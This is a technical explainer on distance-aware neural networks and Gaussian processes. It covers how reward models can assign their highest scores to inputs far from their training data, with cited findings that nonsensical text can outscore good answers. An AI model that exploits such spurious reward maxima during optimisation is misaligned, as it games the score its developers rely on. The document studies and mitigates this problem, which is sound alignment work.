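# Neural networks that return to a default away from their training data, and where their learned rewards peak

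## Why ordinary networks can score highest far from their data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training so that the function fits a collection of examples. The examples largely determine the output for inputs that match or resemble them. For other inputs, the output depends on the architecture and on accidents of training, and an ordinary network may return its highest value for an input unlike anything in its data. Some architectures instead have a default, a value that their output or their confidence approaches as the input moves away from the training data. Researchers call a network distance-aware if its uncertainty rises with that distance. Much of the work on such networks concerns image classifiers, but it is also relevant to a problem in AI alignment, where developers train one network to score behaviour and then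 look for the behaviour that scores highest.

### Reward models and their maxima

The scoring network is a reward model. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form as a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number for how preferable the response is. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labelled with which response is better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network's weights to fit these probabilities to the labels.

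Developers typically build a reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a linear layer that has a single output, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. The new layer is called the head. The layers before it form the feature map φ, which turns an input x into a list of numbers called features. The score is r(x) = w·φ(x) + b, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant.

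Developers can maximise the reward in several ways. In rejection sampling, a language model writes a number of candidate responses and the developer keeps those with the highest scores. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm changes the language model so that its responses score higher on average. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual objective as the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting point. A larger β keeps the language model closer to where it began, which leaves less room to increase the reward. This penalty limits how far the language model moves but does not change the reward model, so the reward maximum (the input that gets the highest score) stays in the same place.

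Engineers who design proteins or materials face the same situation without a language model. They fit a network to measured designs, then search for the design with the highest predicted value. Kim and Gu (2025) review this field in *Offline Model-Based Optimization* and warn that such a search can lead to designs in regions without data, where the network's errors make its estimates misleadingly high.

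The regions far from the training data are enormous. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, with each coordinate running from 0 to 1. Pictures of handwritten digits occupy a tiny part of that space, and a point picked at random looks like static. Similarly, nearly all strings of words and word fragments are nonsense. The region where realistic inputs like the training data lie is called the data manifold, and an input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution.

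If the set of allowed inputs is small, one can find the reward maximum by scoring every input. Christian and colleagues did this for ten open reward models, scoring every single-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or word fragment, and the vocabularies held about 128,000 or 256,000 of them. One model's top answers included "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder", which are sensible. Longer responses leave more room for unexpected high scores. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found meaningless text that averaged scores of 33.64 and 43.78 from a top-ranked reward model, compared with 17.48 for reference answers written by GPT-5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the larger gap, about 26 points, gives a probability of almost 1 that a person would prefer the gibberish.

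### Straight lines beyond the data

Networks built from rectified linear units are the clearest example of how high scores can arise far from the data. Each unit computes ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector (the bias) and applies ReLU to every entry of the result.

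For any input, each ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, ReLU keeps some entries and sets the rest to zero, so the whole network reduces to one matrix multiplication plus a constant, f(z) = Vz + a. The inputs that share an on/off pattern form a convex region with flat sides. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, so it has finitely many regions. The network is therefore piecewise linear (strictly, piecewise affine, because of the constant term).

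*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that a ray, the set of points βx for growing β, eventually stays in one of the network's linear regions. This happens because there are finitely many regions, and a straight line that leaves a convex region cannot return to it. In the last region, the score is sβ + a, with a fixed slope s. If s is positive along even one ray, the score rises without limit, and the reward model has no maximum on an unbounded domain.

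A small example shows how the slope comes about. Suppose the true reward for an input x is 6x − x², which peaks at x = 3 with a value of 9. Network A has training data only at x = 0, 1 and 2, where the true rewards are 0, 5 and 8, and it fits them exactly with two hidden units:

A(x) = 5·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1)

Network B also has data at x = 3 and 4, with rewards 9 and 8, and fits all five points with two further units:

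B(x) = A(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 2) − 2·ReLU(x − 3)

| x | True reward | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| 6 | 0 | 20 | 6 |
| 10 | −40 | 32 | 2 |

Beyond its data, network A keeps rising indefinitely with a slope of 3. Network B slopes down at −1 there, so its maximum is correctly at x = 3, even though its values further out are badly wrong. In this example, piecewise linearity does not misplace the maximum once the data include the downturn.

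An input space with hundreds of dimensions has far more directions leading away from the data than the two available in one dimension, and the training inputs hardly vary along many of them. Suppose network B has a second input, z, which is 0 in every training example, and a unit that contributes 0.1·ReLU(z) to the score. The gradient for the weight on z is proportional to z, so it is zero throughout training, and the weight stays at its random initial value unless some extra rule shrinks it. The network still fits the data perfectly, but raising z to 1,000 adds 100 points to the score, which no longer has a maximum because it keeps rising with z.

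Real inputs often have limits, as pixel values do. A continuous function on a closed box always has a maximum, and a piecewise-linear one reaches it at a corner of one of its pieces. The corner may be a kink inside the box, as for network B without z, or a point on the boundary. On the range from 0 to 10, network A scores highest at x = 10, where its score is 32 and the true reward is −40.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. For a piecewise-linear function of one variable, it is the slope of the steepest piece, which is 5 for both A and B. A small Lipschitz constant slows the score's climb away from the data but does not reverse it. For example, a score that rises at a slope of 0.1 still gains 100 points over a distance of 1,000.

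Current transformers mostly use smooth relatives of ReLU, such as GELU, to which the argument about regions does not strictly apply. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of unit by training small networks to reproduce x² between −3 and 3. The ReLU network roughly followed the line 6x − 9 beyond the right edge. A GELU network also grew without limit on both sides, with slopes of 5.50 to the right and −5.93 to the left, and 14 of the 15 GELU networks in a wider test did the same. A network of sigmoid units, whose individual outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, so its highest outputs were also outside the training range, where the largest value was 9.

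### How certain and how soon

The main theorem of Hein and colleagues concerns the confidence of classifiers. A classifier computes one score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The largest probability is the network's confidence. They proved that for almost every input x, the confidence at the scaled input αx tends to 1 as α grows. The proof follows from the ray argument. In the last region, each class score is a straight line in α, so the score with the largest slope exceeds the others by a growing margin, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

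The theorem applies when the network is piecewise linear, the domain is unbounded, and no two classes have identical slopes in any region. Hein and colleagues regard the last condition as a very weak demand on a normally trained network. They contrast piecewise linear networks with radial-basis networks, whose confidence provably becomes almost uniform across the classes far from the data.

A reward model has one output and no softmax over classes, so only the ray argument carries over directly. But its comparisons can become similarly certain. If the score rises along a ray, σ(r(αx) − r(y)) tends to 1 for any fixed response y, so the model predicts with growing confidence that people prefer the remote input.

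Image pixels have a fixed range of values, and the theorem gives no guarantee within that range, so Hein and colleagues tested image classifiers directly. They multiplied random-noise images by a growing factor until the classifier's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 28.1 for one trained on house numbers, and 8.1 and 9.9 for two trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the permitted range. After the researchers projected them back into that range, between 98.7% and 99.9% still received a confidence above 95%.

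The researchers also measured the networks' confidence on noise images before and after searching for similar images that raised it. Before the search, average confidence was 0.463 for the MNIST network and 0.825 for the CIFAR-10 network. The search changed no pixel by more than 0.3, yet it raised the average to 1.000 on all four networks, and the images still looked like noise. Training the networks to be unconfident on such noise helped a good deal inside the box. Outside it, the median scaling factor rose to about 3 × 10^15 for MNIST but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

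The ray argument puts no limit on how far out the last straight piece begins, so it could start too far away for any optimiser to reach. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that trained networks straighten out early. Their theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared loss in the "neural tangent kernel" regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns in infinitesimal steps. Along any direction v, the slope of the prediction at distance t from the origin approaches a constant, and the difference between them shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

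In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the predictions of ordinary finite networks straightened even faster. They trained networks of two and four layers in more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and settings, then tracked each network's predictions along 5,000 random directions, from the edge of its training range out to ten times that range. In more than 96% of cases, a straight line accounted for over 99% of the variance in the predictions. The target functions were simple, such as quadratics and cosines, and the inputs had at most eight dimensions, so these figures may not hold for large models.

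The same work describes a case where straight continuation is right. If the true function is linear and the training data surround the origin in every direction, the idealised network recovers the function everywhere, given enough data. In the experiments, the error outside the data was much larger when one input dimension was constant or had only one sign during training. The unused input z in the example above is such an input.

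### Drift towards a constant

Other evidence suggests the opposite. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that on many out-of-distribution inputs, a network's predictions cluster near the "optimal constant solution", the single answer that would minimise the average training loss if the network ignored its input. This is the mean of the training labels for squared error, and the overall frequency of each class for a classifier.

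The researchers trained networks on eight datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, product photographs from OfficeHome, skin lesions, faces labelled with ages, two sets of animals and objects called BREEDS, and Amazon reviews. The test inputs came from shifted versions of the same material, such as sketches in place of photographs, patients from other countries, reviews by other users, or pictures with added noise and blur. To measure the size of a shift, they trained a second model to tell the test inputs from the training inputs. The more easily it could tell them apart, the closer the first network's predictions were to the constant. This held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for three loss functions.

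In Kang and colleagues' explanation, trained weight matrices respond strongly only to the small set of directions that the features of training inputs occupy. The features of a shifted input overlap less with those directions, so the features shrink from layer to layer until little remains except the biases, which are the same for every input. When Kang and colleagues computed a network's output with the features at a late layer set to zero, it was close to the best constant answer.

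This does not contradict the theorems, which concern inputs scaled without limit. A sketch or a blurred photograph has pixel values in the usual range, and Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes inputs of length at most 1. They start from ReLU networks without biases, in which multiplying the input by α also multiplies the output by α. If an unfamiliar image yields an output a hundredth of the usual size, scaling that image by 1,000 makes the output ten times the usual size. Rocha and colleagues reconcile the results similarly, and restrict their claim of unlimited growth to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers.

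The drift also holds only on average over a test set, and an optimiser has to find only one exception. Kang and colleagues report such exceptions. When they altered images of digits with a gradient step designed to cause errors, a classifier's predictions moved away from the constant, and the images' features were larger than normal at every layer. In the age-predicting network, blur moved predictions towards the constant, but speckled "impulse" noise moved them away from it, to higher ages. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. A reward model that has learned to associate reward with a surface feature could behave similarly, since a search can find inputs with more of that feature than any training example has. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet characterise when the drift occurs.

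Transformers do contain one component that limits their outputs, which is layer normalisation or a close relative of it. This operation rescales the values within a layer to a standard spread. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that an infinitely wide network with at least one such operation, trained to convergence, has a bounded expected output whatever the training data. Without it, some datasets make the expected output grow without limit. In their small-scale tests, plain networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while normalised ones soon levelled off. The guarantee depends on the training process, because other weight settings can fit the data equally well and break any bound. Because its formula has the number of training examples as a factor, the bound can also be far above every reward in the data. A text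 model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit has a maximum output even without normalisation, but the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found shows that high scores can still occur far from ordinary text.

Even when a reward model drifts to a constant, the constant may be high. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) finetuned Llama 2 7B to predict whether an answer to a quiz question was correct, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. For questions on subjects the model already knew, half of the training answers were correct. For unfamiliar questions, one version of the training data contained only correct answers and another only wrong ones. On new unfamiliar questions, predictions approached 1 for the model trained on the first version and 0 for the model trained on the second. The first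 model therefore gave nearly full reward even to wrong answers when the questions were unfamiliar enough. In later reinforcement learning experiments, Kang and colleagues found that overestimated rewards tended to do more harm than underestimated ones.

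## How a Gaussian process returns to its prior

In a Gaussian process, the modeller chooses the default in advance, and a formula gives the rate at which predictions approach it away from the training data. Ordinary networks also drift towards a constant on many, but not all, unfamiliar inputs, but their training data determine that constant. Many distance-aware networks are designed to imitate Gaussian processes.

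### Prior, kernel and posterior

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The distribution before any data is called the prior, and the distribution updated on the data is called the posterior. The standard textbook is Rasmussen and Williams's *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006).

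The modeller specifies the prior with two ingredients. The prior mean m is the expected output before any data. It is often 0, but any constant or function will do. The kernel k(x, x′) measures how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. The most common choice is the radial-basis kernel:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²)

Here s² is the prior variance, the uncertainty about the output at any single input before training. The length scale ℓ is roughly how far the input must move before the function can change much. The kernel value is close to s² for two inputs that nearly coincide and close to 0 for two inputs many length scales apart.

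Suppose the data are n inputs with observed outputs y, each of which includes random noise with variance τ². Let K be the n × n table of kernel values between training inputs, I the identity matrix, and c(x) the list of kernel values between a new input x and each training input. Dive into Deep Learning's *Gaussian Process Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the posterior for a non-zero prior mean:

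mean(x) = m + c(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

variance(x) = s² − c(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ c(x)

In the first formula, y − m is the difference between the observations and the default. The inverse matrix gives noisy observations less weight and keeps two nearly identical training inputs from counting as independent evidence. The list c(x) then weights the result by similarity to the new input. The second formula starts from the prior variance and subtracts the amount by which the data reduce uncertainty about the output at x. It does not contain y, so the variance depends on where the training inputs lie but not on the rewards observed there.

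Garnett's textbook chapter *Gaussian Processes* works out the simple case of a single observation without noise. If ρ is the kernel value divided by s², the posterior mean is m + ρ(y − m) and the posterior variance is s²(1 − ρ²). The table shows the results for a prior mean of m = 2, a prior variance of s² = 9 and one observed reward of y = 8.

| Distance from the data point | Similarity ρ | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
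|---|---|---|---|
| 0 length scales | 1.000 | 8.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 length scale | 0.607 | 5.64 | 5.69 |
| 2 length scales | 0.135 | 2.81 | 8.84 |
| 3 length scales | 0.011 | 2.07 | 9.00 |

The argument for many data points is similar. Let D be the distance from x to the nearest training input. Every entry of c(x) is at most s² exp(−D²/2ℓ²), which tends to 0 as D grows. The correction to the mean depends on x only through c(x), so it also tends to 0, and the mean tends to m. The correction to the variance contains c(x) twice, so it shrinks in proportion to exp(−D²/ℓ²), and the variance rises to s².

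A larger dataset only slightly delays the return to the prior. Multiplying by the inverse matrix lengthens a vector by at most a factor of 1/τ², so the data can lower the variance by at most n·s⁴·exp(−D²/ℓ²)/τ². With 10,000 data points, s² = 1 and τ² = 0.1, the variance five length scales from the nearest data point is within 0.000002 of its prior value. These limits alone do not locate the reward maximum, because the mean can rise beyond the data before it falls back.

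The prediction error can keep growing after the variance has levelled off at s², as Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*. In the earlier example, the true reward 6x − x² falls to −40 at x = 10. A Gaussian process with data between 0 and 4, a length scale of 1 and the prior from the table would predict about 2 there, with a standard deviation of 3. The predicted reward no longer climbs as network A's did, but it is still too high by 14 standard deviations.

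Modellers usually fit ℓ, s² and τ² by choosing the values that make the observed outputs most probable. In their chapter *Regression*, Rasmussen and Williams generated points from a Gaussian process with a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fitted them with two wrong length scales. With a length scale of 0.3, the fitted noise fell to 0.00005 and the error bars widened rapidly away from the points. With a length scale of 3, the fitted noise rose to 0.89, because the model treated variation in the function as noise. The observed outputs were clearly more probable under the true length scale than under either alternative.

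In a common variant of the kernel, each input dimension has its own length scale. If a Gaussian process with this kernel is trained on network B's data, where the second input z is always 0, the length scale for z has no effect on the fit, so the data cannot determine it. If that length scale is 1, raising z to 1,000 returns the prediction to the prior, but if it is a million, the same change hardly affects the prediction or its uncertainty.

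### Kernels that fade and kernels that do not

Duvenaud writes in *The Kernel Cookbook* that the choice of kernel determines almost all of a Gaussian process's behaviour on new inputs. Rasmussen and Williams call a kernel stationary if it depends only on x − x′, so that shifting both inputs by the same amount leaves their similarity unchanged. The radial-basis kernel is stationary, but stationarity alone does not make a Gaussian process return to its prior. A constant kernel is also stationary, yet it gives every pair of inputs the same similarity, and a periodic kernel regains its full similarity at every period, so with either one the data can influence predictions arbitrarily far away.

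Stationary kernels that fade with distance do so at very different rates. Three length scales from a single noise-free observation, the prediction under the radial-basis kernel keeps 1.1% of the observation's deviation from the prior mean. It keeps 5% under the exponential kernel exp(−r/ℓ), where r is the distance and ℓ is the length scale, and 32% under the rational quadratic kernel with α = 1/2, which blends many length scales. Rasmussen and Williams also describe piecewise-polynomial kernels that are exactly zero beyond a chosen distance, so predictions farther than that from all the data equal the prior mean.

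With a linear kernel, the predicted reward can keep moving away from the prior mean as the features grow. The usual head of a reward model computes w·φ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the feature vector. A Gaussian prior on w and b turns this head into a Gaussian process whose kernel is φ(x)·φ(x′) plus a constant, with suitable scaling. In the simplest version, k(x, x′) = xx′, one observed reward of 5 at x = 1 with a noise variance of 0.25 gives a posterior mean of 4x and a variance of 0.2x². At x = 10 the model predicts 40, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. The uncertainty grows, as *Regression* notes for linear models in general, but the mean grows faster. Even after subtracting two standard deviations, the score rises with a slope of about 3.1, so growing uncertainty is not enough to keep a cautious score from rising without limit.

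ReLU networks lead to kernels with the same defect. The outputs of a very wide network with random Gaussian weights approximately follow a Gaussian process. RBC Borealis, a Canadian bank's research institute, builds such networks with one layer of ReLU units and notes that the resulting functions are non-stationary. Without biases, these functions scale in proportion to their input, so k(αx, x′) = αk(x, x′) for any positive α. With a prior mean of 0, the posterior mean and standard deviation at αx are α times their values at x. A positive prediction therefore grows linearly along the ray from the origin through x, much as in Hein and colleagues' argument about trained networks.

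Networks of sigmoid-shaped units correspond to another non-stationary kernel. Functions drawn from it level off far from the origin, at a height that varies from one function to the next. The data can therefore influence predictions even at great distances, so these predictions need not return to the prior mean.

### The argument for a uniform default

None of this explains why the prior should be a good prediction far from the data. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, give a reason that applies to classifiers. They divide the possible inputs into a training domain, where the model can learn the true class probabilities, and everything else, where it has no information. The model has to make predictions in both.

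They judge predictions with a strictly proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Examples are the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, and the Brier score, which is based on squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome. They reject calibration error, which compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, because a model that ignores its input and always predicts the overall class frequencies can be perfectly calibrated.

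The next step in the argument is to treat prediction as a minimax game against nature. The model's probabilities are chosen to minimize the worst-case loss over the true labels that nature could choose. Inside the training domain, these labels must follow the distribution that produced the data, but outside it they can be anything.

The total loss is the sum of the losses inside and outside the domain. The worst case at each outside input is independent of the others, so the problem can be solved one input at a time. Under the log loss, the worst case is that the true class is the one with the lowest predicted probability. With K classes, that probability cannot exceed 1/K, and it equals 1/K only if the prediction is uniform. For ten classes, the uniform prediction has a worst-case loss of 2.30, while a prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others has a worst-case loss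 of 4.61. The Brier score gives the same ranking, with 0.90 for the uniform prediction and 1.81 for the confident one.

The best strategy overall is to weight the model's learned prediction by the probability that the input belongs to the training domain, and a uniform prediction by the probability that it does not, then add the two. A Gaussian process classifier with a fading kernel approximates this behaviour. If every class score has a prior mean of 0 and the same prior variance, the scores have identical distributions far from the data, so the predicted probabilities become equal.

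To apply the mixture, a model must estimate how likely an input is to belong to the training domain. Liu and colleagues conclude that this requires distance awareness. They call a model distance-aware if some summary u(x) of its uncertainty, such as its variance, equals v(d(x)), where v is a monotonic function and d(x) is the average distance from x to the training data under a metric suited to the subject. An ordinary classifier isn't guaranteed to be distance-aware, because its confidence depends on an input's distance from the boundaries between classes. It will be confident about an input far from all the training data if that input is also far from every boundary.

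The radial-basis Gaussian process is their model example, but it does not quite fit the definition. Suppose half the training inputs are at −10 and half at 10. The average distance to the data is 10 at both the empty midpoint, 0, and the training inputs at 10, so the definition requires equal uncertainty at both. But a Gaussian process with a length scale of 1 and little noise is nearly certain at 10 and almost as uncertain as its prior at 0. Liu, Lin and colleagues' *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), an earlier version of the argument, averages squared distances, which makes the midpoint count as closer to the data than the training inputs are. Distance to the nearest training inputs better describes what governs the Gaussian process's variance.

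The step from the mixture to distance is also informal. The minimax solution requires the probability that an input belongs to the training domain, which a model could in principle estimate without measuring distances.

Liu and colleagues themselves call the uniform strategy conservative. It assumes that the labels outside the domain are as damaging as possible and that all classes differ in meaning. In practice, unfamiliar inputs are often related to known classes. For example, a pickup truck from CIFAR-100 is out-of-distribution for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-10 has a truck class, so a prediction that favours "truck" is more sensible than a uniform one. The argument therefore supports a uniform default when nothing is known about the unfamiliar inputs, but is weaker when familiar features still carry information.

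Reward prediction has no equivalent of the uniform prediction. A reward can be any real number, so every prediction has an unbounded worst-case squared error, and none is best by that measure. If the modeller assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 10, the minimax prediction under squared error is the midpoint, 5. But if all the training examples have rewards between 0 and 4, a default of 5 gives unfamiliar inputs a higher predicted reward than any reward in the training data.

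A comparison has two classes, since either response may be preferred, and the uniform prediction is a probability of one half. The Bradley–Terry formula gives this probability only when both responses have the same score, so an unfamiliar response would need to match the score of whichever response it is compared with. No single score can match two familiar responses whose scores differ. Adding the same constant to every score also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a prior mean of 0 has no particular meaning until the modeller decides which responses should score above 0 and which below.

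### Why a plain Gaussian process fails on images and text

Gaussian processes work well when the inputs have a modest number of meaningful dimensions. Rasmussen and Williams used one to predict the torque at one joint of a robot arm from 21 positions, velocities and accelerations. Its squared error was 1.1% of the variance in the torque, compared with 7.5% for linear regression.

Distances between raw images are much less informative. Changing every pixel of a 28 by 28 image by 0.1 moves it a distance of 2.8 and leaves a handwritten digit legible. Erasing seven white pixels moves it only about 2.6 but may open the loop of a 9 and turn it into a 4. No single length scale suits both changes. With a short one, predictions for many ordinary digits would return to the default, while with a long one, altered digits would count as familiar. Text has the same problem, since adding "not" can reverse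 the meaning of a sentence while changing very little of it. Liu and colleagues therefore want a metric for sentences that reflects their meaning rather than the number of edits between them.

A separate length scale for each pixel would let the model discount irrelevant pixels, but it would add hundreds of parameters to fit. Nemani and colleagues explain that fitting them requires more training data, and that each step of the fitting has to invert the n × n matrix again.

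The computation needed for that inversion grows with the cube of n, so doubling the data multiplies it by eight. Rasmussen and Williams had 44,484 training examples for the robot arm and found that exact inference required too much computation, so they used an approximation built on 4,096 of them. For a million examples, the matrix alone would have 10¹² entries and occupy 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each. Deep distance-aware networks therefore usually apply the kernel to learned features instead of raw inputs, and replace exact inference with approximations that need less computation.

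## When the highest predicted reward lies near the data

Far from its data, a Gaussian process with a fading kernel predicts its default. Whether this keeps the highest predicted reward near the data depends on how the default compares with the best rewards in the data. The exact condition and the worked examples below follow from the posterior formulas and do not come from a published study.

### A bound on the distance

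With the radial-basis kernel, the posterior mean is the default m₀ plus one bump for each training input xᵢ:

mean(x) = m₀ + Σ aᵢ exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / 2ℓ²)

The weights aᵢ are the entries of s²(K + τ²I)⁻¹(y − m₀). Let m* be the highest posterior mean at any training input. Without noise, m* equals the highest observed reward.

Suppose that m* is greater than m₀, that x is a maximiser of the posterior mean, and that D is the distance from x to the nearest training input. Each bump adds at most |aᵢ| exp(−D²/2ℓ²) at x. Since x scores at least as well as the best training input,

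m* − m₀ ≤ mean(x) − m₀ ≤ (Σ|aᵢ|) exp(−D²/2ℓ²)

Solving for D gives the bound:

D ≤ ℓ √(2 ln(Σ|aᵢ| / (m* − m₀)))

Every maximiser therefore lies within this distance of some data point. At least one maximiser exists, because the mean is continuous and returns in every direction to m₀, which is below m*.

In an example with a length scale of 1, a prior variance of 1, no noise and a default of 0, the rewards are 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1. The weights are about −0.337 and 2.204. The posterior mean peaks at 2.01 near x = 1.09, slightly beyond the data point with the higher reward. The bound places the peak within 0.69 of the nearest data point. Leaving out the negative weight, which can only lower the mean, tightens the bound to 0.44.

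A large dataset can make the sum of the weights large, but the sum affects the bound only through the square root of a logarithm. With noise variance τ² and a prior variance of 1, the sum is at most n/τ² times the largest difference between an observed reward and the default. Suppose there are 10,000 data points, τ² is 0.1, and m* − m₀ is half that largest difference. The ratio inside the logarithm is then at most 200,000, and every maximiser lies within 4.9 length scales of the data.

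A kernel that fades more slowly gives a weaker guarantee. With the same ratio of 200,000, the exponential kernel allows a distance of 12.2 length scales. The rational quadratic kernel with α = 1/2 allows about 200,000 length scales, which is no practical restriction.

The bound uses the kernel's measure of distance, so it guarantees a realistic maximum only if inputs within a few length scales of the data are realistic. Changing an image's pixels slightly can change what it depicts, as the example of the 9 and the 4 showed. If the kernel compares learned features, the bound applies to distances between features, not inputs.

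A model that favors points near the data also misses higher rewards when the true reward keeps rising beyond them. Network A's three data points stop short of the true peak of 9 at x = 3. Network A's predicted reward keeps rising indefinitely, while a Gaussian process fit to the same data, with a default of 0 and a length scale of 1, peaks near x = 1.92, where the true reward is 7.83. With a length scale of 2, it peaks near x = 2.35, where the true reward is 8.58.

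### A default above the best reward

Suppose instead that the rewards at x = 0 and x = 1 are −2 and −1, and the default is still 0. The weights become about −2.204 and 0.337. The posterior mean is above −1 for all x > 1 and for all x below about −1.24. It peaks at about 0.02 near x = 2.8, then approaches 0 from above. Every distant input therefore has a higher predicted reward than the best input in the data. In many dimensions, the same would be true of almost the whole input space.

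The peak's location depends only on the difference between the rewards and the default. Lowering the default to −3 in this example reproduces the curve from the first example, shifted down by 3, with its peak again near x = 1.09. On an unbounded domain, the default must be below m* for the distance bound to hold. If it is above m*, inputs arbitrarily far from the data score higher than every training input.

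The table shows how the default moves the maximum when the observed rewards are 1 and 2.

| Default | Location of maximum | Predicted reward there | Distance to nearest data point | Bound on that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.51 | 11.52 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 1.09 | 2.01 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 1.54 | 2.21 | 0.54 | 1.80 |
| 1.9 | 1.75 | 2.34 | 0.75 | 2.54 |
| 3 | 2.82 | 3.02 | 1.82 | none |

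In the first row, the extremely low default causes a different error. The two bumps have to raise the prediction by more than 100 at both data points, and they overlap between the points, where the prediction rises to 11.52. The maximum is close to the data, but its predicted reward is far above any observed reward. This overshoot comes from the smoothness of the radial-basis kernel. Under the exponential kernel, the prediction falls to about −10 halfway between the points, and the maximum is exactly at x = 1. A modeller who wants a safe margin should therefore set the default moderately below the best reward, relative to how much rewards vary.

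When observed rewards are noisy, m* can be well below the highest one, because the posterior mean averages out lucky observations. A default just below the highest observed reward may therefore still be too high.

### Subtracting uncertainty

A cautious score can make up for a default that is too high. The lower confidence bound is the posterior mean minus c times the posterior standard deviation, for some multiplier c. Far from the data, it tends to m₀ − cs, where s is the prior standard deviation. A training input with posterior mean m* and standard deviation σ* beats the far region if

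m* − cσ* > m₀ − cs

The data reduce the uncertainty at that input, so σ* is smaller than s, and any multiplier above (m₀ − m*)/(s − σ*) works.

In the example with rewards −2 and −1 and a default of 0, the threshold is exactly 1. With a multiplier of c, the far region scores −c, while the better data point always scores −1 because its reward is known without noise. At a multiplier of 1 the two scores are equal, but the maximum is already back at about x = 1.65. It moves to about 1.22 at a multiplier of 1.5 and about 1.02 at 2. From about 2.07 upward, the maximum is exactly at the data point, because the uncertainty rises faster than the predicted reward on both sides.

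The larger the error in the default, the larger the multiplier has to be. If the default were 10 above the best reward and the prior standard deviation were still 1, the multiplier would have to exceed 10. A penalty that large would also rule out most modest improvements on the data.

This remedy works because a fading kernel stops the mean from rising. With a Bayesian linear head on ReLU features, the mean and the standard deviation can both grow forever. In the last linear region along a ray, the feature vector is αu + v, where α is the distance along the ray and u and v are fixed vectors. If the head's weights have posterior mean w̄ and covariance Σ, the slope of the lower confidence bound approaches

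w̄·u − c√(uᵀΣu)

The cautious score rises without limit if this slope is positive along any ray. In the earlier example of a linear kernel with one observed reward of 5 at x = 1, the mean was 4x and the standard deviation about 0.45x, so only a multiplier above 8.9 keeps the score from rising. More data raise the multiplier needed. With 100 such observations, the mean is about 4.99x and the standard deviation 0.05x, so the multiplier has to reach almost 100. The added observations reduce the uncertainty about the slope near the data, and the model applies the same slope, with the same small uncertainty, at every distance.

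Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved a similar result for classifiers with two classes. They kept a trained ReLU network as the feature map and replaced the last layer's weights with a Gaussian distribution that has mean μ and covariance Σ. A standard approximation then gives a confidence of σ(|z|), where σ is the logistic function and

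z(x) = μ·φ(x) / √(1 + (π/8) φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x))

As the input moves away along a ray, the numerator and the denominator both grow linearly, so z approaches a constant. The confidence therefore approaches a limit below 1, whereas in an ordinary ReLU network it tends to 1. This limit can still be well above one half. For a single weight with mean 4 and variance 0.2, it is about 0.9999994. Kristiadi and colleagues show that a larger prior variance reduces the confidence far from the data, but warn that it also reduces confidence on familiar inputs.

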